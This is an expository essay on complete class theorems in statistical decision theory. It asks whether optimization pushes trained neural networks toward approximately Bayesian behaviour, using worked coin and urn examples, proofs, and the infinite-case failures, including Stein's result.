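# Do non-dominated learned policies have to be approximately Bayesian?

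## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Complete class theorems are results in statistical decision theory, the branch of statistics that treats inference as a choice under uncertainty. Abraham Wald proved the first of them in the 1940s. They concern policies, which are rules that map what someone has observed to an action or a prediction. A policy is non-dominated, or admissible, if no other policy does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. A Bayes policy has the best average result under a given prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. By these theorems, every non-dominated policy is, under certain conditions, a Bayes policy for some prior.

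Training a neural network is a search for a policy that performs well, and this suggests an argument about what the search will find:

1. Every non-dominated policy is a Bayes policy for some prior.
2. Optimization removes dominated policies.
3. To be a Bayes policy for some prior amounts to having beliefs and updating them on evidence.

So trained networks become approximately Bayesian agents.

If the argument worked, we could use it to describe advanced AI systems before anyone had built them. The three-line version above is a composite. Several writers have defended parts of it, mostly with reservations that it leaves out.

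### Where the premises come from

In *Complete Class* (2018), Abram Demski offers complete class theorems as "a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory". The better-known foundation is the Dutch book argument, in which a person whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability accepts a set of bets that together lose money for certain. Demski objects that this justifies a constraint on real decisions by what would happen in a hypothetical game with a bookmaker. A complete class theorem instead guarantees that the person could have followed another policy that does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one.

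Demski deals only with finitely many states and observations, and warns that this is "not a minor theoretical convenience", because the case for Bayesianism weakens when the sets are unbounded. The post is about how a decision maker ought to choose, and does not discuss neural networks or what training produces.

The link to training comes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who in 2021 proposed a search for "selection theorems": results about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection or machine learning will produce across a broad class of environments. Wentworth counts complete class theorems among the existing examples. Because these theorems concern dominance and not selection, he adds that if the space of strategies is rich enough and the process can find the strategies that dominate, selection should produce a strategy that is at least approximately Bayesian.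 This also requires that the theorem's assumptions "can actually be fit to the selection process". Wentworth is not confident that they can, and sees "major problems in their implicit assumptions" as the main reason the current theorems fail for real agents, especially humans. He also takes the theorems to establish only equivalence in behaviour, which is weaker than premise 3.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more forceful case for premise 2 in *Optimized agent appears coherent*. An agent that prefers San Francisco to San Jose, San Jose to Berkeley, and Berkeley to San Francisco can spend $150 on taxis and end up where it began. Reinforcement learning or a programmer would tend to remove that habit, even without a theory of rationality, because the loss is obvious and easy to fix. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence takes more computation than any bounded agent has, and that harmless inconsistencies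 might survive. Yudkowsky even expects, "with high probability", that some highly optimized architectures evade the argument altogether, and so concludes only that human observers should not expect to predict a specific incoherence in a highly optimized agent ahead of time.

Arguments of this kind must explain why real machines would come to behave as the theorems describe. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that the theorems cannot bring this about by themselves. The agent might have an incentive to reform itself, or the process that produces it might favour coherence. Premise 2 relies on the process.

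Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a related argument that goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Yudkowsky. It says that an agent that violates any of four axioms about preference is open to a series of trades with a guaranteed loss. Highly capable AI will not be open to such trades, so it will behave as if it maximized expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how desirable the outcomes are. Bales finds that the argument fails as stated, because nobody has constructed such a series of trades for agents that violate the continuity axiom. An agent violates this axiom if, for example, it refuses to risk a bad outcome for a better one however small the risk. The complete class route avoids this gap only because it assumes a numerical loss from the start. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the related objection that the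 complete class theorem presupposes complete preferences.

### A guess about two coins

Suppose a box holds one of two coins. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. The two possible coins are the states, and Θ is the set of both states. We see the result of one flip and have to guess which coin is in the box. A policy turns the result into a guess, and it may randomize. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. A policy's risk in a given state is its expected loss when that state is the true one, which here is the chance of guessing wrong.

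| Policy | Risk if it is the 80% coin | Risk if it is the 20% coin | Prior probability of the 80% coin that makes this a Bayes policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the coin that favours the side shown | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% to 80% |
| Always guess the 80% coin | 0 | 1 | 80% or more |
| Always guess the 20% coin | 1 | 0 | 20% or less |
| Guess the coin that favours the other side | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |

Guessing with the flip dominates guessing against it, because its risk is lower by 0.6 in both states. It does not dominate always guessing the 80% coin. That policy ignores the evidence, but it is non-dominated because it has zero risk when the 80% coin is in the box. No other policy can match this, since any other policy sometimes names the 20% coin.

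Given a prior that puts probability p on the 80% coin, a policy's Bayes risk is the average of its risks weighted by that prior. Guessing with the flip has a Bayes risk of 0.2 for every p. Always guessing the 80% coin has a Bayes risk of 1 − p, which is below 0.2 when p is above 0.8. The last column of the table comes from comparisons like this one.

A policy's Bayes regret is its Bayes risk minus the lowest Bayes risk possible under the same prior. A policy is ε-Bayes if its Bayes regret is at most ε for some prior, and approximately Bayesian if this holds for a small ε. Guessing against the flip has a Bayes regret of at least 0.6 under every prior, so it is not approximately Bayesian.

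*On Experiments* (2025), a recent treatment of the theorem, describes picking an admissible algorithm as equivalent to picking a prior. That is slightly too strong, because an algorithm can fit many priors. Guessing with the flip fits any prior from 20% to 80%, and the guesses don't narrow that range. Premise 1 requires only that every admissible algorithm fits at least one prior, which a short geometric proof establishes for finite problems.

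### How updating comes in

Averaging the risks before the flip and taking the policy with the lowest average involves no updating. The same policy results from waiting for the flip, revising the probability of each state by Bayes' rule, and then choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under the revised probabilities, called the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the products so that they add up to one.

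If the prior probability of the 80% coin is 90% and the flip comes up tails, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the posterior probability of the 80% coin is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. The 80% coin is still the better guess. A person with this prior would therefore guess the 80% coin after either heads or tails, and someone who saw only the guesses couldn't tell that the flip had considerably changed the person's beliefs.

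With forecasts, more of the updating shows. Let the coin's chance of heads be some unknown θ between 0 and 1, and let the prior be uniform, so that it favours no value over another. After 32 flips there are 5 heads and 27 tails. A coin with chance θ gives that sequence the probability θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷, and since the prior is flat, the posterior is proportional to the same expression. The forecast for the next flip, known as the posterior predictive, is the average of θ under this posterior:

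∫θ⁶(1 − θ)²⁷ dθ ÷ ∫θ⁵(1 − θ)²⁷ dθ = 6/34 ≈ 0.176.

In general, h heads in n flips give a forecast of (h + 1)/(n + 2), as though the person had seen one head and one tail before the first flip. The raw frequency is 5/32, about 0.156. A different prior gives a different forecast from the same flips. If θ can only be 0.2 or 0.8, with equal prior probability, then after these flips 0.2 is about 18 trillion times more probable than 0.8, and the forecast is almost exactly 0.2.

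Bayes' rule redistributes probability among states already in the model. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, makes the philosophical point that updating accounts for how probability changes over a domain but leaves open how the learner came to represent that domain. In the coin case, someone had to assume that the flips are independent and that θ is constant. These assumptions exclude a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, and updating on more flips cannot add it to the model.

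### Networks that learn from their input

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error (the loss), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model is a neural network, usually a transformer, that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual training loss is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

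After training, a network's weights stay fixed, but it can still adapt to a new task from examples in its input, which is called in-context learning. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) studies this in several settings, of which coins are the simplest. A small transformer is trained on sequences of flips, with a new θ drawn for each sequence from a training prior. In one version the prior is uniform, and in another θ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Because θ changes each time, the weights can't store its value for the next sequence, but they can store what all the sequences have in common, namely that the flips are independent and that θ comes from this prior. The network has to get any information about a particular coin from the flips in its input.

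In decision-theoretic terms, the hidden θ is the state, the network with its weights fixed is the policy, and the loss is log loss. When the sequences come from the training prior, no predictor that sees the same flips has a lower expected log loss than the posterior predictive. The best forecast after 5 heads in 32 flips is therefore 6/34 under the uniform prior and practically 0.2 under the other prior. This is more specific than the complete class theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable prior exists. Here the experimenter chose the prior and can calculate the forecast before testing the network.

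### What "Bayesian" could mean for a network

If a network forecasts 6/34 in that case and gives the matching answer in every other, its behaviour is Bayesian, meaning that some prior would justify it. We still wouldn't know how the network computes its forecasts. For sequences of 32 flips, a table with 33 entries, one for each possible number of heads, would give the same forecasts without representing any belief about θ.

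A stronger reading of the claim is that something inside the network represents the probabilities of the different values of θ, changes with each flip as Bayes' rule requires, and is used to make the forecast. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's beliefs from its behaviour, using language models that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. The paper points out that a model could recommend the right flight without holding the right beliefs, because many different beliefs lead to the same policy and many policies lead to the same best choice. With the two coins in the box, for example, priors of 30% and 60% produce identical guesses.

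The same worry came up in the comments under Demski's post, in an analogy with bargaining. When several people reach an efficient deal by haggling, an observer can always find weights for their interests afterwards under which the deal maximizes the weighted total. The commenter jessicata objected that such weights are "a rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure", and said that this also counts against Bayesianism. Demski replied, "I basically agree with this criticism", so it would be wrong to attribute premise 3 to him.

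Bales sets aside the question of whether a system actually calculates expected utility, because a system that acts as if it maximized expected utility is just as predictable as one that does the calculation. That seems right if we already know the relevant probabilities and utilities, but it helps less if we know only that some suitable probabilities and utilities exist.

Researchers also call the training process itself Bayesian, which is easy to confuse with the other uses of the word. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from small random batches of data, so each step is noisy. If the step size stays constant, the weights move towards an optimum and then bounce around near it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, with suitable settings, the bouncing weights approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior over the weights. *Is SGD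 a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares how often training ends at a particular function with that function's posterior probability given zero training error. The two correlate well, and the paper concludes that training behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser".

In that work, the states are settings of the weights, or the functions they produce, and the evidence is the entire training set. The finding could hold for an image classifier that processes each picture separately and learns nothing from its input after training. A transformer could also predict coin flips exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes even if its training did not resemble any kind of posterior sampling. The argument about non-dominated policies concerns the trained network's behaviour and computation. Premises 1 and 2 cover only behaviour, so the step from behaviour to beliefs inside the network depends entirely on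 premise 3.

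## Why every non-dominated policy is Bayes in a finite problem

Premise 1 is a theorem when there are finitely many states, observations and actions. To prove it, we represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its risk in each state, and get the prior from the slope of a line that touches the set of these points.

### Policies as points

The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* include an urn problem small enough to work through in full. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls. Urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of the urns, and we must name the urn after seeing the ball's colour. The loss is 10 if we name urn 2 when the ball came from urn 1, 6 if we name urn 1 when it came from urn 2, and 0 if we are correct.

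A deterministic policy assigns an urn to each colour, so there are 2³ = 8 of them. In general, n actions and m observations allow nᵐ deterministic policies. To find a policy's risk in a state, we multiply the probability of each observation by the loss from the action that follows it, and add the products. The policy that names urn 1 only after a green ball misidentifies 30% of the balls from urn 1 and 20% of those from urn 2. Its risks are 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so we can plot it as the point (3, 1.2). With k states, each policy is a point in k-dimensional space.

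| Colours after which the policy names urn 1 | Risk if urn 1 | Risk if urn 2 | Prior probability of urn 1 that makes this a Bayes policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | up to about 15% |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | about 15% to 55% |
| Blue | 8 | 2.4 | none |
| Red | 9 | 2.4 | none |
| Red and blue | 7 | 4.8 | none |
| Red and green | 2 | 3.6 | none |
| Blue and green | 1 | 3.6 | about 55% to 71% |
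| All | 0 | 6 | about 71% or more |

A policy may also randomize by picking one of the eight rows at random, with fixed probabilities, and then following it. The risks of this mixture are the averages of the rows' risks, weighted by those probabilities. The risk set is the set of all points that some policy achieves. It is convex because mixtures of any two policies fill the straight segment between their points.

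We could instead randomize after seeing the ball, but *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* proves that any such policy is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. The weight of each deterministic policy is the product, over all observations, of the probabilities that the randomized policy gives to its actions. Suppose we name urn 1 after green, urn 2 after red, and urn 1 with probability 9/22 after blue. This is equivalent to following the "blue and green" row with probability 9/22 and the "green" row with probability 13/22. So the risk set in a finite problem is a polytope, a solid with flat sides and finitely many corners. In the urn problem it is a polygon.

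### The separating hyperplane

Let δ be any non-dominated policy, with risk point s = (s₁, …, sₖ). Let Q be the set of points that are no higher than s in any coordinate and lower in at least one. A policy with a risk point in Q would dominate δ, so Q and the risk set have no point in common.

Both sets are convex. The separating hyperplane theorem states that a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, can pass between any two convex sets that have no point in common. In numbers, there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, not all zero, such that

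w₁q₁ + … + wₖqₖ ≤ w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ

for every point q in Q and every point r in the risk set.

None of the weights can be negative. Q contains points whose first coordinate is as low as we like, so if w₁ were negative, lowering that coordinate would raise the left side until the inequality failed. The same argument applies to the other weights. We can therefore divide the weights by their sum to get non-negative numbers π₁, …, πₖ that add up to one and so form a prior.

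It remains to show that δ is a Bayes policy for this prior. The points of Q come arbitrarily close to s, so the inequality also holds for s itself:

π₁s₁ + … + πₖsₖ ≤ π₁r₁ + … + πₖrₖ for every r in the risk set.

The left side is the Bayes risk of δ under π, and the right side is the Bayes risk of any other policy. So no policy has a lower Bayes risk under π than δ, which completes the proof.

Demski outlines this argument, and *Statistical Decision Theory* (Rougier, 2015) gives a close variant with a hyperplane that touches the risk set at s. The argument uses the convexity of the risk set and the finite number of states. It would also work with infinitely many actions or observations. With infinitely many states, a non-dominated policy may not be Bayes, and *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) notes that this can happen even when the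 unknown state is a point in ordinary finite-dimensional space.

The theorem also applies to policies that randomize, such as the mixture with probability 9/22. The mixture's risk is 24/11, about 2.18, for both urns, and its point lies on the segment between (3, 1.2) and (1, 3.6). The line through that segment has weights 6/11 and 5/11, which are the prior probabilities of urns 1 and 2. Under this prior, every point on the segment has a Bayes risk of 24/11, and no policy does better, so the mixture is a Bayes policy. A Bayesian with this prior is indifferent between naming the two urns after a blue ball, so randomizing gains nothing.

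### From the prior to the actions

With the two coins, averaging the risks in advance and updating after the flip led to the same policy. Rougier calls the general result the Bayes Rule Theorem, and its proof is short. Written out, the Bayes risk of a policy δ is

Σₓ Σ_θ π(θ) P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)),

where P(x | θ) is the probability of observation x in state θ and L is the loss. The action that the policy takes after x affects only the part of the sum that belongs to x. So we can minimize the whole sum by choosing the best action for each observation separately. The products π(θ) P(x | θ) are proportional to the posterior, and the best action after x is therefore the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

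With an even prior on the urns, naming urn 1 after a blue ball adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 1.2 to the Bayes risk, and naming urn 2 adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1, so urn 2 is the better answer. After a green ball, naming urn 1 adds 0.6 and naming urn 2 adds 3.5, so urn 1 is better. By the same calculation, urn 2 is better after a red ball. Together these answers make up the policy in the "green" row, which has a Bayes risk of 2.1. We found this policy, the best of the eight, by choosing the better answer for each colour separately instead of comparing whole policies.

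### An example without observations

Demski illustrates the need for mixtures with a choice between four actions in two possible worlds. The agent observes nothing before choosing. One action is worse than all the others, so we can leave it out. Action A gives a payoff of 1 in the first world and 10 in the second. Action B gives 2 in both. Action C gives 10 in the first world and 1 in the second.

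Neither A nor C dominates B, because B has a higher payoff than A in the first world and a higher payoff than C in the second. But B is not optimal under any prior. If the first world has probability p, the expected payoff is 10 − 9p from A and 1 + 9p from C. These add up to 11 for every p, so the larger is always at least 5.5, while B's expected payoff is 2.

If A, B and C were the only policies, B would be non-dominated without being a Bayes policy, and the theorem would be false. The theorem is true because it also allows mixtures of policies. Tossing a fair coin to decide between A and C gives an expected payoff of 5.5 in each world. This mixture dominates B, as does any other mixture of A and C that picks A with a probability between 1/9 and 8/9. If a class of policies lacks such mixtures, the theorem doesn't guarantee that its non-dominated policies are Bayes.

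de Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, describe the underlying step as a change in the order of "for all" and "there exists". For every prior there is something better than B, namely A if p is below one half, C if it is above, and either of them at exactly one half. It is a stronger claim that a single policy is better than B under every prior. The theorem allows us to infer the stronger claim from the weaker one. Game theorists know this case as the Wald-Pearce lemma: if an action is not the best response to any belief, then some mixed strategy does better than it in every state.

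We have to compare whole policies, because a single run can mislead. In another of de Oliveira and Lamba's examples, a CEO can invest in a project in two rounds that cost 1 each. If the CEO completes both rounds, the project returns 4 in the good state and nothing in the bad state. We see the CEO invest in the first round and then stop, which loses 1 in either state. Not investing at all would have lost nothing, so the CEO seems to have made a mistake that no beliefs could justify.

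But suppose the CEO expected to learn the state after the first round. The policy "invest, then continue only if the news is good" gains 2 in the good state and loses 1 in the bad one. Never investing gains nothing in the good state, so it does not dominate this policy. If p is now the probability of the good state, the policy's expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one third. So a non-dominated policy can produce a sequence of actions that is worse in every state than some alternative.

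A single run can still rule out every Bayesian explanation, as de Oliveira and Lamba show with a firm that chooses between two technologies. The right one pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, but both payoffs shrink if the firm waits before choosing. If they shrink by more than a fifth, the firm gets less than 4 by waiting, even if it learns which technology is right. Tossing a fair coin immediately has an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is right, so no prior and no information can justify waiting.

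### Bayes policies that something dominates

Conversely, a Bayes policy is non-dominated if its prior has full support, meaning that the prior gives every state a positive probability. Suppose another policy dominated such a Bayes policy δ. Its risk would be no higher than δ's in any state and lower in at least one. Because every state has positive weight, its Bayes risk would also be lower, which contradicts the assumption that δ has the lowest Bayes risk.

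This proof fails if the prior assigns probability zero to the states in which the other policy does better. Suppose a coin is either two-headed or fair, and we must say which after seeing one flip, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer. A policy that always answers "two-headed" has a risk of 0 for the two-headed coin and 1 for the fair coin. A policy that answers "two-headed" after heads and "fair" after tails has risks of 0 and 0.5, so it dominates the first. Both are Bayes policies for the prior that gives the two-headed coin probability 1. Under that prior tails never occurs, so the answer after tails doesn't affect the expected loss.

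Full support also ensures that Bayes' rule always gives a posterior. The rule divides by the prior probability of the observation, so it fails when that probability is zero. If the prior has full support, every observation that can occur in some state has positive probability.

### When the prior can have full support

In Rougier's version of the theorem, a policy in a finite problem is non-dominated if and only if it is a Bayes policy for some prior with strictly positive values. This is correct, but the separating hyperplane alone does not prove it, because the hyperplane can be parallel to an axis and so give some state a weight of zero.

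The commenter jessicata pointed out this possibility under Demski's post, and Demski agreed that the hyperplane theorem gives only "≤" where he had assumed "<". Rougier's proof has the same gap, because it assumes that every hyperplane touching the risk set at a non-dominated point has strictly positive weights. In the urn problem, always naming urn 1 is non-dominated, but one line touching the risk set at its point, (0, 6), corresponds to the prior that is certain of urn 1 and so gives urn 2 zero weight. The gap is harmless here because the lines for priors of 80% or 90% on urn 1 also touch the set at that point. We still need to show that, at each non-dominated point, at least one touching hyperplane has strictly positive weights.

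In 1953, Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved a theorem about closed, bounded convex sets. Woo and Goodrich (2003) summarize it in *Maximal Points of Convex Sets in Locally Convex Topological Vector Spaces*. Applied to risks, the theorem implies that every non-dominated point has points arbitrarily close to it that are Bayes for a prior with full support.

In a polytope, every non-dominated point is itself Bayes for some full-support prior, not just arbitrarily close to points that are. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument for an economics problem with the same mathematics, in which the coordinates are people's utilities and the prior is a set of weights on people. For any one full-support prior, the points with the lowest Bayes risk form a face of the polytope, such as a corner or an edge. A polytope has only finitely many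 faces, and each face includes its boundary, so the points that are Bayes for some full-support prior form a closed set. Every non-dominated point is arbitrarily close to this set, and a closed set contains all such points, so every non-dominated point is in it.

With a continuum of actions, the risk set can have a curved edge, and then the stronger form can fail even with two states. In jessicata's example, a forecaster gives a probability f that a coin will land heads. The two outcomes are the states, and the loss is (1 − f)² if the coin lands heads and f² if it lands tails. Always forecasting 0 is non-dominated because every other forecast has a higher loss when the coin lands tails.

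If a prior gives heads a probability of h, the expected loss is h(1 − f)² + (1 − h)f², which is lowest at f = h. Forecasting 0 is best only if h = 0, so the only prior that justifies it gives tails a probability of 1. With h = 1%, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.01, and a forecast of 1% has 0.0099. A small enough positive forecast beats 0 for every positive h, because raising f slightly above 0 reduces the loss under heads by about 2f and adds only f² to the loss under tails.

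The first half of the theorem still holds here, since forecasting 0 is a Bayes policy for some prior. But the conclusion is weak, because that prior rules out heads and so gives no weight to how badly the forecast does if heads comes up. If we allow only forecasts in whole percentages, the problem becomes finite and a full-support prior exists again, because forecasting 0 is then a Bayes policy for every h up to 0.5%.

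The limits of policies that are Bayes for full-support priors include every non-dominated policy, even when the risk set is curved. Forecasting 0, for example, is the limit of forecasts of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on. But with three or more states, these limits can also include dominated policies. Che and colleagues describe a convex set, adapted from Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell, in which a sequence of points that are Bayes for full-support priors converges to a dominated point.

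They replace the limit with an exact condition for closed convex sets. In terms of risks, a policy is non-dominated if and only if it remains after a finite series of rounds, each with its own prior. Each round keeps only the remaining policies with the lowest Bayes risk under its prior, and the last prior must have full support. For the two-headed coin, a first round with all the prior probability on two heads keeps every policy that names that coin after heads. A second round with an even prior then removes those that might also name it after tails.

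### How far from Bayes a dominated policy is

Real training will rarely produce a policy that is exactly non-dominated, so the argument about neural networks requires an approximate version of the theorem. Another policy dominates δ by a margin of ε if its risk is at least ε lower than δ's in every state. Duanmu and Roy prove one direction in a few lines. If another policy dominates δ by ε, then its average risk over the states is at least ε lower than δ's under any prior, so δ has a Bayes regret of at least ε under every prior.

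The other direction follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which is about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Imagine that a challenger picks an alternative policy δ′ while an opponent picks the state θ. The opponent then pays the challenger the improvement, R(θ, δ) − R(θ, δ′), where R is the risk. Both players may randomize. A randomized choice of policy is just another policy, and a randomized choice of state is a prior. In a finite problem each player has finitely many options to randomize over, and the minimax theorem then implies that it makes no difference who has to commit first:

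max over δ′ of min over θ of [R(θ, δ) − R(θ, δ′)] = min over π of max over δ′ of Σ_θ π(θ)[R(θ, δ) − R(θ, δ′)].

On the left, the challenger commits first and the opponent answers with the state in which the improvement is smallest, which gives the largest margin by which any policy dominates δ. On the right, the opponent commits to a prior and the challenger answers with the best policy for it, so the improvement is the Bayes regret of δ under that prior. The opponent picks the prior that minimizes this regret. The largest margin of dominance therefore equals the smallest Bayes regret over all priors. De Oliveira and Lamba use the same identity, for a single action, to prove the Wald-Pearce lemma.

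In Demski's example, both sides equal 3.5. The fair mixture of A and C yields 5.5 in each world, which is 3.5 more than B. Every other mixture yields less than 5.5 in at least one world, so none has a larger margin. For the other side, B's regret is the larger of 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p, minus 2. This is smallest at p = 1/2, where it is 5.5 − 2 = 3.5.

In the urn problem, the "red and green" policy has risks of 2 and 3.6. The "blue and green" policy dominates it with risks of 1 and 3.6, but the margin is zero because the risks are equal if the ball came from urn 2. A mixture that follows "blue and green" with probability 17/22 and "green" with probability 5/22 has risks of about 1.45 and 3.05, which are 6/11 (about 0.55) lower than those of "red and green" in both states. The smallest Bayes regret of "red and green" is also 6/11, and it occurs under the prior that puts probability 6/11 on urn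 1.

In a finite problem, a policy is therefore ε-Bayes if and only if no other policy dominates it by more than ε in every state. If training continues until no such policy exists, the learned policy is ε-Bayes. Since ε is measured in the same units as the loss, whether 0.01 is small depends on the scale of the losses in the problem.

At ε = 0, the condition is slightly weaker than being non-dominated. A policy that always names the two-headed coin meets the condition, because no policy can improve on its risk of zero for that coin. Another policy dominates it by doing equally well on that coin and better on the fair one. The first policy is still Bayes under a prior that gives the fair coin probability zero.

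## What changes when the problem is infinite

In a finite problem, premise 1 requires only that mixtures be available. With infinitely many states, a non-dominated policy might not be Bayes for any prior, and with infinitely many actions, there might be no non-dominated policy. Wald therefore attached conditions to his theorems.

### Wald's conditions

Most of the conditions concern compactness. A set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. A set of real numbers is compact exactly when it is closed and bounded. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both ends, but not if it leaves out 0. The whole real line is not compact either.

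Duanmu and Roy restate a theorem that Wald published in 1947. It gives conditions under which every Bayes policy is non-dominated and, for every policy, there is a Bayes policy with no higher risk in any state. The states must form a compact set in ordinary finite-dimensional space. The probability density of the observation must be continuous in the observation and the state together, and the loss from each action must be continuous in the state. The actions must also be compact, in the sense that every sequence of actions has a subsequence whose losses converge, uniformly over the states, to those of some available action. Each prior must have only one Bayes policy.

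Duanmu and Roy assume less. They show that if the set of states is compact and every policy's risk is continuous in the state, then a policy is Bayes if and only if no other policy dominates it by a positive margin. Their proof uses mathematical logic, but a more elementary proof shows what each condition does.

If nothing dominates a policy δ by a positive margin, then for any finite set of alternatives, some prior makes δ at least as good as all of them. Otherwise, by a hyperplane argument like the one for finite problems, some mixture of the alternatives would improve on δ in every state. Because the state space is compact and the risks are continuous, the improvement would have a positive minimum, so the mixture would dominate δ by a positive margin, contrary to the assumption.

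The finite case must still be extended to all alternatives. Each alternative has a set of priors under which δ is at least as good. This set is closed because risk is continuous, and the space of all priors is compact because the state space is. In a compact space, a family of closed sets has a common member if every finite subfamily does. The finite case gives a common prior for any finite number of these sets, so some prior belongs to all of them, and δ is Bayes for that prior.

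In an infinite problem, a policy can be non-dominated without being Bayes for any prior, as an example from Duanmu and Roy shows. Suppose a coin's chance of heads θ can be any number above 0, up to and including 1. We see one flip and estimate θ with squared error as the loss. Always estimating 0 has a risk of θ². Nothing dominates this policy, because any policy that sometimes gives a higher estimate does worse when θ is small enough. But the best estimate under any prior is the average of θ under the posterior, which is always above 0, so always estimating 0 isn't Bayes for any prior.

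The set of states in this example is not compact, because 0 is missing. Duanmu and Roy add 0 as the label for a second copy of the two-headed coin. The labels then form a compact set, but the risk of always estimating 0 jumps from nearly 0 to 1 at the new label, and the policy is still not Bayes. If 0 instead labels a coin that never lands heads, the risk is continuous, and always estimating 0 is Bayes for the prior that puts all its probability on that coin.

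Compact actions help ensure that non-dominated policies exist, though this proof does not require compactness. In another of Duanmu and Roy's examples, there is only one state and nothing to learn from the observation. The action is any number above 0 and up to 1, and the loss equals the action. Choosing c/2 dominates choosing c by a margin of c/2, so every policy is dominated, and it is vacuously true that every non-dominated policy is Bayes. An optimizer that kept replacing its policy with one that dominates it would never finish. It could still bring its loss close to 0, since choosing 0.01 is 0.01-Bayes.

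### Estimating the mean of a normal distribution

The best-known failure of the theorem occurs in an ordinary problem, estimating the mean of a normal distribution. We see a number x from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ, which can be any real number, and we estimate θ, again with squared error. x can also stand for the sample mean of several observations, because that mean is normally distributed around θ too, and rescaling gives the same problem.

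The obvious policy is to estimate x. Its risk is the variance of x, which is 1 for every θ. Now take a normal prior for θ with mean 0 and variance K. The best estimate under this prior is Kx/(K + 1), which shrinks x slightly towards 0. Its risk is K²/(K + 1)² + θ²/(K + 1)², and since θ² averages K under the prior, its Bayes risk is K/(K + 1). The sample mean therefore has a Bayes regret of

1 − K/(K + 1) = 1/(K + 1).

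At K = 99 the regret is 0.01, and we can make it as small as we like by increasing K. So the sample mean is ε-Bayes for every ε > 0.

It is not exactly Bayes for any prior, normal or otherwise. Let m(x) be the probability density that a prior implies for the observation before we see it. Differentiating m gives

m′(x) = m(x) × (posterior mean of θ − x).

If the posterior mean equalled x for every x, then m′ would be zero everywhere and m would be constant over the whole real line. A probability density cannot be constant over the whole real line, because the total probability would be infinite or zero. Wald's conditions fail here because the real line is not compact. As K grows, the priors spread out and do not converge to any prior.

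The sample mean is nevertheless non-dominated. Suppose another policy dominated it. Risks are continuous in this problem, so the other policy's risk would be lower by at least some c > 0 throughout an interval of some length h. When K is large, the normal prior gives that interval a probability of about 0.4h/√K, so the other policy's Bayes risk would be lower by at least about 0.4ch/√K. But no policy can improve on the sample mean's Bayes risk by more than 1/(K + 1), which shrinks faster as K grows, so the other policy cannot exist. For example, at K = 1,000,000, an improvement of 0.01 over an interval of length 1 near the origin would lower the Bayes risk by about 0.000004, but no policy can lower it by more than 0.000001. Statisticians call this proof technique Blyth's method.

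### Stein's result

Now suppose there are d unknown means, with one observation of each, and the loss is the sum of squared errors. The risk of the sample mean is d, and its Bayes regret under independent normal priors of variance K is d/(K + 1). In two dimensions, Blyth's method no longer works with these priors, because the probability of a small disc and the regret both shrink in proportion to 1/K. The sample mean is still non-dominated, which can be proved using other priors.

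In 1956 Charles Stein showed that in three or more dimensions the sample mean is dominated. The James–Stein estimator, published in 1961, multiplies the vector x by 1 − (d − 2)/|x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared observations. To see why this helps, replace d − 2 with an unspecified number c and expand the squared error. Integration by parts then gives a risk of

d − [2c(d − 2) − c²] × E(1/|x|²),

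where E denotes the average over x. The bracket is largest at c = d − 2, where it equals (d − 2)². With three or more dimensions this is positive, so the risk is below d wherever the true means are. With two dimensions the bracket is −c², and shrinking of this kind only does harm.

In ten dimensions, if all the true means are zero, the average of 1/|x|² is 1/8. The James–Stein estimator's risk is then 10 − 64/8 = 2, while the sample mean's is 10. This advantage shrinks toward zero as the true means move away from the origin, and is only about 0.006 at a distance of 100. The James–Stein estimator therefore does not dominate the sample mean by any fixed positive margin.

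The sample mean in ten dimensions is therefore dominated and still ε-Bayes for every ε. With K = 999 its regret is 0.01, because under that prior the vector of means typically lies about 100 units from the origin, where little improvement is possible. In a finite problem, a dominated policy can have zero regret only under a prior that gives some states zero probability. All the normal priors here have full support. So even if training produced an ε-Bayes policy with a tiny ε, its risk in some states could be five times that of another policy that is never worse.

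### Substitutes for an ordinary prior

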